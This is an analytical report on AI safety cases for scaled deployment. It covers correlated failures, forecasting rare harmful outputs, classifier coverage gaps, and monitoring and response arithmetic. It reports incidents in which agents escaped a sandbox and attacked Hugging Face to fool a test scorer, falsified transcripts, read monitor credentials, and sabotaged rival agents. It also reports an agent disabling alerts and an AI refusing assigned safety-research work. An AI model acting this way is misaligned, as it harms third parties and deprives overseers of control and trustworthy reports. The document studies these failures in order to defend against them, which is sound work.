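An update from the developer can trigger the same failure in many copies of a model, since it can change every copy on the same day. An attacker could also do this by hiding instructions in a popular software package. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes two ways bad behaviour can reach many agents. Agents may pass it to one another, or many agents may encounter the same feature of a shared environment, such as a company's code repository. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, sees signs of agents influencing one another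 in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated that attack on an unsanctioned message board.

The evidence for spread between agents is mixed. Anderson notes that OpenAI's agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. He also cites a 2026 study in which Papadopoulos and colleagues found that this kind of spread is currently easy to prevent. The shared environment seems the better-founded worry, because that risk doesn't require agents to influence each other.

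Anderson concludes that a safety case would fail if it relied on evidence that current models have no consistent aims across situations. That evidence was the strongest part of Anthropic's April argument about Mythos Preview. He accepts that correlated failures are less dangerous than a coordinated plot. But a million copies can fail together in one unusual situation without sharing any aim, which supports his conclusion.

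Correlated errors also weaken safeguards that use the same model as the system they check. Suppose an agent writes harmful code in one task out of 100, and a reviewing model misses one harmful change out of 100. If their errors are independent, harmful code gets through in one task out of 10,000. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent and overlooks half of the agent's own mistakes, harmful code gets through in one task out of 200. Anderson therefore wants each monitor to be a different model from the one it checks, ideally from a different family.

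### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to people who may send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate in advance what will happen at the larger scale.

The method relies on a model's answers to the same query varying. A query that gets a refusal today may get dangerous instructions on the ten-thousandth attempt. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records only that the answer was safe, not how likely the query was to produce an unsafe one.

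The researchers measure this probability for every query in a sample and keep the ten highest values. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten scores and extend it.

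Suppose, for illustration, that the worst query among 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and the worst among 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). On the fitted line, the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst query among 10,000 would succeed once in 100 attempts, and the worst among 100,000 once in ten. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

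From the same line, the researchers can estimate the share of queries above any chosen elicitation probability. They can also estimate the chance of at least one failure when n queries each receive one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed.

For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence. Their method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent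 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Even so, the new method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. The line came from only ten values, so another sample might have given a different one.

The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users find new uses for a model or attackers adapt to it. Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold. They expect the line to continue that far but could not check. The line also can't account for a trigger missing from the whole sample, because the ten queries that came closest to failure did so for other reasons. The formula for at least one failure treats queries as independent draws, so it can't predict that thousands of customers will meet the same trigger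 on the same day.

The amount of computation needed is a further obstacle for agents. In most of the experiments, the researchers computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. When they sampled complete answers instead, they needed at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in all. If each sample were a ten-hour agent run, that would take at least ten million hours.

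### Outside companies and their instructions

A company that builds a product on a model usually gives it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users don't see. The model's developer can't test every system prompt that customers will write. To imitate this variety, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts that assigned it various personalities and fields to assist in, such as sales or medicine. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown.

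Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned choice the more likely one. These results are useful evidence that the method works for ordinary instructions as well as for attacks. But the researchers acknowledge that a multiple-choice answer may not predict what a model does with real tools.

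A developer can also miss failures that are concentrated in a few setups. Suppose 10,000 companies use the coding agent in equal amounts, and ten of them have combined instructions and tools in a way that makes it fail in one task out of 100. If the agent never fails elsewhere, its average failure rate is one in 100,000. A developer who tests 200 randomly chosen setups has about an 82 per cent chance of missing all ten bad ones, no matter how many tasks it runs in each. A customer with a bad setup that runs 1,000 tasks a day averages ten failures a day.

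Dividing the safety case between developer and customer therefore makes sense for external deployment. A developer that promises safety for every possible customer setup is vouching for systems it has never seen. It can vouch for the model and the safeguards on its own servers, and list the tools and permissions it has assumed. A bank that connects the agent to its payment system knows what that system can reach, so the bank should write that part of the case.

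### Conflicts and errors among agents

Tests of one agent at a time also miss harm that arises between agents. A workspace with n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. If each pair had a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful conflict, ten agents would cause about one conflict in 200 such workspaces, and a thousand agents would cause about 50 in a single workspace. A hundredfold increase in agents would therefore increase conflicts about 11,000-fold.

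Anthropic tested such a conflict after seeing similar behaviour in real deployment. It had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and at first unaware of the others. With every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and ended rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

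Each agent had a legitimate instruction, and an ordinary test with only one agent in the workspace would have shown a normal attempt at the job. The experimenters created the conflict by giving the agents incompatible orders, and two departments of a large company could easily do the same by accident.

Newer models were more likely to settle these conflicts by truce. Over four hours, 98 per cent of Claude Mythos 5's 120 runs ended that way, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled. But Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before the truce, so a developer who counted only truces would overlook the damage done beforehand.

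Agents can also fail as a group without any hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were known only to individual agents. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, so those models' excellent individual scores were almost no guide to how they performed as a group.

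Shared notes can preserve a problem after the agent that caused it has stopped. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, describes a case from safety research in which Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make a model misaligned. Claude would improve known methods but refused to invent new ones. Anthropic discovered the refusals three days later, when someone went through the notebook by hand.

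Mowshowitz doubts that the refusal was wrong, since the task was to find new ways of making models dangerous. He and Anthropic are concerned that staff didn't know about it. When many agents work from one notebook, a later agent may treat an earlier one's decision to leave something out as part of the assignment. Three days is a long time in such a system. A test that starts each agent with an empty notebook can't detect this problem.

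A malicious user can exploit the division of work between agents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. Anderson explains that the group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. He also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that this approach defeats monitors that examine each agent separately. A safety case for a group of agents therefore needs tests of the whole group, at roughly the size and with the same shared files it will have in deployment.

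### The missing biological-weapons classifiers

Wider deployment also gives a developer more places to forget a safeguard. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models protected by classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day, according to figures from the August Risk Report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

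The contractors' traffic carried a marker that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The marker turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of what the classifiers would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out a person seeking such a weapon.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because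 most of the conversations were short. That seems reasonable, but it relies heavily on Sonnet 5's ability to recognise harmful requests, since staff read only 92 transcripts.

The incident is more damaging to the safety argument. Anthropic rated the risk as very low in its February report, while the gap was open, and now admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its rating for February to low. It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it hasn't found.

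If a safeguard covers a share c of the traffic and stops a share m of the dangerous requests it sees, then 1 − c × m of all dangerous requests get through. With 99 per cent coverage and a classifier that stops 99.9 per cent, about 1.10 per cent get through. If the classifier missed only a tenth as many, 1.01 per cent would still get through, nearly all of it in traffic the safeguard doesn't cover. These figures are optimistic because they assume that dangerous requests are spread evenly. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would look for a way into the uncovered traffic, and Anthropic admits that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

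In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain an access key and ran models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned about the problem from an outside tip and cut off the contractors within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

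Agents can widen a gap in oversight by starting more agents. Mowshowitz describes a case in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use was unmonitored, gave an agent an open-ended task. The task involved starting other agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents also ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff found out because an agent deleted other people's jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident.

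A safety case should therefore list every route to the model, including those used by contractors, testers and the company's own agents. Staff can regularly check each route by sending a harmless test message that the classifier is supposed to block. If the model answers, there is a gap in the classifier's coverage, and if the message is blocked but doesn't appear in the logs, there is a problem with logging. Testing the classifier alone would have revealed neither problem, because the classifier wasn't faulty.

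### Released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer enforce any scope. Anyone who downloads the weights can run as many copies as their computers allow, give them any permissions and leave them running for a month. They can also remove the developer's classifiers and train the model further, producing a model that the alignment tests didn't cover. The developer can forbid all this in a licence, but it can't see most violations or recall the copies.

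Anderson notes that open-weight models rely on refusals for safety and remain highly vulnerable to users who split harmful tasks into parts. Of Clymer and colleagues' four kinds of argument, inability fits open-weight models best. The developer would have to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even after further training, and that this would hold indefinitely, because the deployment has no end.

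Releasing weights has safety benefits too. Independent researchers can examine the model directly, and a hospital can run it on an isolated machine so that patient records never leave the building. Users' changes may also make the copies less likely to all fail in the same way. These benefits are reasons to release models whose worst uses are tolerable, but they don't help contain a dangerous one.

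A developer can lose some control over its model without publishing anything, because someone else can train a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation. According to Mowshowitz, the August Risk Report warns that the new model might have the same dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. A safety case that assumes the developer controls every copy needs evidence about both theft and distillation.

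### What wide use reveals

A disadvantage of narrow deployment is that rare faults stay hidden. A fault that occurs once in a million tasks will take nearly three years, on average, to appear in a trial of 1,000 tasks a day. In a wide deployment of 10 million tasks a day, it will occur about ten times a day. If people notice and report one occurrence in 20, the first report will typically take two days in the wide deployment and about 55 years in the trial.

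This is a strong argument for wide use when each failure is small. Developers can turn what they learn into new tests, and they can learn from each other. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. Anthropic says it published its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

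But the developer gets this information only when the model fails. If the developer needs five days to correct the fault, the widely used model will fail about 50 more times in the meantime, while the one in the trial probably won't fail at all. Use also reveals only the faults that somebody notices. Contractors and models exchanged 133 million messages without anyone reporting that the classifiers were missing, because nothing went visibly wrong. And when a shared trigger makes every copy fail, the developer gets no warning before the disaster.

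A developer can get some of the evidence more safely by widening access in stages. It might give a new version 1 per cent of the traffic for a week, then 10 per cent, then all of it. If the new version has a fault that makes every copy fail, the first stage limits the damage to 10,000 failures instead of a million. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also track the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic and forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. This would give developers some warning before the first harmful answer, at least for faults that build up gradually.

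Releasing a model in stages helps much less against an outside trigger that occurs once in several years, because the trial week will probably pass without it. The developer can make a single trigger less likely to reach everyone by keeping some customers on an older version or a different model. This adds work, because each model needs its own tests and its own list of what it can reach.

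## What containment, monitoring and response add

A spending cap or a staged release limits the damage even if nobody notices that an agent has gone wrong, but developers also rely on safeguards that work only if somebody notices in time. OpenAI organised its plans around containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response after agents from its own tests broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In the formula expected loss = N × p × (1 − m) × s, alignment mainly lowers p, the chance of a harmful failure per task, while the other three mostly affect m and s.

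Containment limits what an agent can reach, which reduces s, the average loss from a failure that isn't stopped. Monitoring and response together raise m, the share of failures stopped in time. Monitoring alone leaves m at zero, because an alert doesn't stop a failure unless a person or system acts on it. Recovery after an unstopped failure also lowers s, as staff restore files from backup, replace leaked passwords and warn the people affected.

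Suppose the coding agent from the earlier sections has 1,000 harmful failures a year, and each would cost $10,000 on average without safeguards. These figures, like the others, are invented.

| Safeguards in place | Failures not stopped | Average loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Containment | 1,000 | $4,000 | $4 million |
| Containment, monitoring and response | 320 | $4,000 | $1.28 million |
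| All of these and recovery | 320 | $2,000 | $640,000 |

The developer has to count each benefit only once. If isolation makes a dangerous command harmless, the developer can count that as a smaller loss or as one fewer failure, but not both. Monitoring may also change the average loss per failure. A monitor that is good at spotting slow, elaborate attacks will leave mostly quick failures, which may cause smaller or larger losses than the ones it catches.

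### Coverage, detection and stopping in time

Three things have to happen before monitoring prevents any harm. The monitor must cover the activity, it must detect the failure, and someone or something must then stop the agent before the harm is done. If c, d and r are the shares of failures that pass each of these steps, then

m = c × d × r

Suppose the monitor covers 95 per cent of activity, detects 90 per cent of the failures there, and staff stop 80 per cent of those before they do harm. Then m is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68 per cent. Out of 1,000 failures, 50 fall outside the monitor's coverage, the monitor misses 95, and staff fail to stop 171 in time. Perfect detection would raise m to 76 per cent, but a perfect response would raise it to 85.5 per cent, so this developer should work on its response first.

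Multiplying is correct here because each share refers only to the failures that passed the previous step. A developer can't combine the 90 per cent from one study with the 80 per cent from another unless both studies used the same sort of failure. Coverage also has to be measured as a share of failures, not of traffic, because failures may cluster in the traffic that the monitor doesn't check. That could have happened in the contractors' conversations that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers missed.

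Published figures on coding agents show that monitoring can have high coverage but a slow response. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, which found that OpenAI monitored about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic but reviewed it some 30 minutes later. If 70 per cent of harmful failures did their damage within half an hour, neither r nor m could exceed 30 per cent, even if the monitor missed nothing. Anthropic also reviewed sessions after they ended, and its staff read roughly thirty summaries a week. At either company, engineers could accept an agent's code before a warning arrived.

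A response that comes after 30 minutes may be soon enough if the agent needs a day to escape an isolated network, but it is useless if the agent can send a payment in a second. So r depends on what the agent can do as well as on the monitor. A company that gives its agent a payment tool lowers r without changing the monitor, and can raise r again by holding each payment for a day.

The value of d also applies to only one model version. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers note that when a developer switches to a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until somebody updates them. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

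### The isolation assumption at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them without its product safeguards to see their full ability, which was acceptable only if the agents could do no harm outside the test. The argument that they couldn't, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had written it down, rested almost entirely on the claim that the agents were isolated from the internet and from one another.

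The claim was false. All the agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through it. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

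The two halves of the isolation claim depended on each other. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own task by running experiments to inform the others. Testing the sandbox with one agent inside would therefore have overestimated how well it could contain a group that shared its discoveries.

OpenAI had several chances to find out that the claim was false. The following dates come mainly from its own technical report.

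| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Does not act on the warning |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the package service | Takes the service offline, blocks the known weaknesses and resumes testing on 7 July |
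| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which discloses the intrusion on 16 July | Does not notice |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems | Connects it with Hugging Face, informs the company and begins containment |

By late May, OpenAI had what safety cases call a defeater for the isolation claim, and on 5 July it had a stronger one. It responded to the second by repairing the weaknesses it had found, and two days later it relied on the same claim again. The agents then took one day to get out by another route. Their earlier success was evidence about the whole barrier as well as those weaknesses, so a reviewer would have asked for new evidence that the barrier held before testing resumed.

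OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or why it mattered, although a different team had seen it in May. This gap in their knowledge makes the individual decisions easier to understand, but it is also a fault in the response, because someone has to be responsible for combining reports from different teams.

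Outside experts disagree about where the main failure lay. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, one of its security experts, calling OpenAI's failure to add monitoring after it knew agents were exploiting the service "nothing short of negligence". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The dates support Williams on this incident, because people received two alerts before the breach and let the tests continue. But a quick response might not be enough against a future model that can escape and do its damage within minutes.

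Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the decisions. METR's investigators had good access to transcripts and staff, but OpenAI's response and planned repairs were outside their scope. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

OpenAI paused some of its work that could run code or reach the internet, and began moving it to stricter isolation. By August it had also expanded its monitoring, with a system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access. It separates each workload from the underlying computer, cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models keep trying to get out.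 Testing with teams is better than testing one agent at a time, but the result still depends on how hard the models try.

### Why the layers failed together

Developers often describe several layers of protection as if each would catch what the last one missed. Suppose containment fails in one run out of 100 and the monitor misses one failure out of 100. It is tempting to conclude that harm gets past both in one run out of 10,000. The correct formula is

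P(both fail) = P(containment fails) × P(monitor fails | containment fails)

The last term is the monitor's failure rate among agents that have already escaped, which may be much higher than its usual rate. Suppose containment fails in one run out of 100 and the monitor normally misses one failure out of 100. If one escaped agent in five also gains a way to blind the monitor, the last term rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21 per cent. Harm then gets past both layers in about one run out of 480, roughly 21 times as often as if the layers failed independently.

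The Hugging Face incident gives reasons to expect such a link. Axios reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. The agents had therefore reached part of the layer that should have caught them, though reading a credential is not the same as using it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, to deceive the test's scorer. A monitor that trusted the same transcripts could have been deceived too.

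A decision by the developer can also remove several layers at once. In the July tests, few of OpenAI's many safeguards applied to the agents that needed them most. The tests lacked the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI's products have, and the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running either. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company acknowledged this gap in October.

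The containment failure may also have weakened the model's alignment. OpenAI had trained the internal research model while agents could already use an unintended message board and reach the internet. In at least one training run, Axios reports, models sometimes earned rewards after exploiting their environment to finish a task. Training under these conditions can teach a model to look for gaps in its containment. It would then be a mistake to treat the model's disposition as a separate safeguard that remains when the sandbox fails.

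Safeguards can lose their independence without an attack. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages applied to them. The same misunderstanding caused an unwanted action and turned off a warning. Human review can also lose its independence through ordinary work. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers note that reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and tend to accept its account of its intent. Over months, agents also write many of the tests and documents that reviewers use to judge what is normal.

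A developer can estimate the missing term directly by giving a red team the access that an escaped agent would have and testing whether the monitor still detects what it does. The developer can also keep the logs and the monitor's credentials where no agent can reach them. OpenAI concludes in its report that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another. That is the right aim, but a safety case needs evidence that the controls are in fact independent.

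### How quickly OpenAI detects and stops a run

OpenAI's expanded monitoring starts with a check that takes little compute and uses more on cases that look worse. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, flag suspicious traffic. A reviewing model then examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the activity still looks suspicious, an investigating agent can read the full history. For sensitive work, another automated check then compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison helps detect falsified transcripts, but only if the earlier checks pass the case on.

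According to Diario TI, OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the traffic the probes don't mark. The company can use this sample to estimate what the probes miss. If the reviewing model finds two real failures in the sample, there are probably about 40 in all unmarked traffic. But the sample can only reveal failures that the reviewing model recognises. And if the probes never mark a certain kind of failure, a single instance has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching the reviewing model.

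In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system. Business Today reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. With that much warning, even a slow response would probably have prevented the breach.

A replay of a known incident is a favourable test. OpenAI had studied the July attack and expanded its monitoring in response, so it knew what the monitors had to find. The recorded agents weren't trying to avoid the new monitors, which didn't yet exist. The company ran the test itself and has published no independent validation. The replay also measures only detection, which did not stop the tests in June and early July, when staff already had alerts.

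A real incident on 20 September is better evidence, since OpenAI didn't choose it as a test. A model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site.

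Coverage and detection worked in September, but the weakness was in the response. If the model had needed only an hour to do serious harm, the quick alert would not have prevented it. The long halt afterwards prevented other runs from using the same gap while OpenAI strengthened its containment.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job receives an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. After a stop instruction, Control Room refuses every further request from that job. If Control Room breaks down, no job's requests go through. The job has no part in enforcing the stop, so an error in its code can't prevent the stop.

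OpenAI's figures measure different intervals, so a safety case can't quote the shortest one as the response time.

| OpenAI's figure | Start of the interval | End of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 minutes | Agents leave the sandbox, in the replay | Security team receives an alert |
| Within 15 minutes | Model reaches the internet, in September | Monitor flags it |
| 3 minutes | Monitor flags it, in September | A person starts the review |
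| At most 35 seconds | Control Room receives an instruction to stop | Model can produce no more output |

With Control Room in place, a reviewer who decided at once could have ended the September run in under 19 minutes. But most of the delay in September came between the start of the review and the shutdown, and Control Room's 35 seconds don't include the time a reviewer takes to decide. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the research process may keep running after the model loses permission to produce output, so a program that an agent has already started might continue to do damage. OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room or figures on how often it has stopped a job or responded to a false alarm.

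A developer can shorten the decision by making it in advance. IANS's experts recommend setting thresholds for unauthorised access, scanning and attempts to get around controls, each with a fixed action such as isolating the agent. Staff on call at night would then need to decide only whether a threshold had been crossed, though they would also need clear authority to act. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that public documents named a role that could approve a model's temporary use before an audit was complete, but none that could withdraw it.

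### From the sandbox to everyday use

OpenAI's November account divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training, the company is less sure of a model's alignment, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. IT之家 reports that employees may then let the model use the internet, Slack, the company's code and internal systems.

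It makes sense to loosen containment as a model moves from training to deployment. A sandboxed model can't do most of the work people want from it, and by deployment the developer has seen more of its behaviour. But each step also removes protections that the earlier safety case relied on. Suppose a sandbox prevents harm from 99 per cent of a model's potentially harmful failures, and monitoring and response stop 68 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 such failures during training, about three cause harm. If the developer then gives the model the access that the sandbox blocked, and monitoring and response still stop 68 per cent of failures, about 320 out of 1,000 cause harm.

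Wider access also makes monitoring harder. On a cluster with no internet, a single outside connection justifies an alarm. In everyday use, agents might make a million legitimate connections a day. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them, staff would have 100 false alarms to check each day. They could set the monitor to flag fewer connections, which would lower d, or take longer to reach each alarm, which would lower r. The value of m measured during training therefore doesn't carry over to deployment, even with the same monitor and staff.

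In external deployment, the customer may control some of the limits. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the company's coding agent can by default change files in its working folder and read most other files the user can read, but its commands have no network access. OpenAI admits that the readable files may include passwords, which the commands can't upload directly while the network is off. A user who allows network access to download software removes that protection.

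A safety case written for the default settings wouldn't cover that user, and neither would one written for training. OpenAI's first guidelines on safety cases address only training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Before widening access, a developer has to find every claim that relied on the old restriction, including claims about how quickly staff would notice a failure, and support each one with new evidence or another safeguard.

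## What published risk reports and current rules cover

A developer can look for the claims that relied on an old restriction only if someone wrote them down. The fullest public attempt to do so is Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, which runs to 186 pages and describes the company's models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic assesses three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section comes closest to a safety case, because Anthropic builds it from eight numbered claims.

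The section focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. Anthropic considered Model 2 slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though weaker in some areas. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily, and according to The Next Web, the company had no plans to release it. An assessment of released models alone would have left out one of the models doing the most sensitive work.

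### The eight claims

The risk at issue is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways. A model could hold back effort on safety research, actively undermine that research, hide flaws in code, or poison the training data of later models. It could also escape with its own weights, keep an unauthorised copy running inside Anthropic, interfere with research at another AI developer, or interfere with decisions in a major government.

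| Claim | What Anthropic argues | What the claim is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Ability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Disposition |
| 3 | Unknown, severe misalignment that shows up in most situations is very unlikely | Disposition |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low | Disposition and ability |
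| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards and use |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |
| 7 | The list of threats is sufficient | Completeness |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low | People's motives and means |

Anthropic combines these claims by sorting misalignment into three groups: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown but dependent on context. For each group, the reasoning amounts to

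risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if nothing stops it × share of harm that safeguards miss

The chance of known misalignment is high because Anthropic has seen examples, so the argument depends on the harm being small (Claim 2) and the safeguards working (Claim 5). For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic makes only a modest claim about its safeguards and relies on such misalignment being very unlikely. Claims 7 and 8 cover whatever falls outside the three groups.

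This is close to the formula used in the earlier sections, but it counts the number of tasks as part of the expected harm rather than as a separate term. A reader therefore can't tell from the claims how much the risk would rise if Anthropic ran twice as many agents next month.

Claim 1 supports most of the others. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. Finding no sign of a hidden aim is good evidence that there is none if models lack this ability, but much weaker evidence if they have it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic admits models may recognise tests more often, and understand their monitoring better, than its researchers believe. That would weaken both the behavioural evidence and the safeguards.

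To support Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen comes from models trying too hard to do the assigned task. It has seen no covert misalignment. It concedes that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests.

Four lines of evidence support Claim 3: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, details of the training process, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic says that two of these make pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely". Whether this conclusion follows depends on how independent the four lines are. Suppose a reader initially puts the probability of misalignment at 10 per cent, and each of two lines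 of evidence would miss a misaligned model one time in five. If the misses are independent, two clean results lower the probability to about 0.4 per cent. If both would miss the same models, because those models can hide their misalignment, the probability falls only to about 2.2 per cent, five times as high. Anthropic also became less confident in its experiments with deliberately misaligned models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

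For misalignment that depends on context, the same evidence is weaker because the behaviour appears more rarely. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't good enough. This argument can weaken quickly as models improve. For a five-step plan, raising a model's success rate on each step from 50 to 80 per cent raises the plan's success rate from 3 to 33 per cent.

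Claim 7 is hard to support in any safety case. Anthropic has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and argues that its eight pathways are enough. But a careful search can still miss something important, as Anthropic's auditors did when they overlooked the kind of situation that led to the break-ins during its evaluations. For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that planting misalignment while evading its monitoring would be difficult and that few people would have a motive to try, though testing a model provides no evidence about people's motives.

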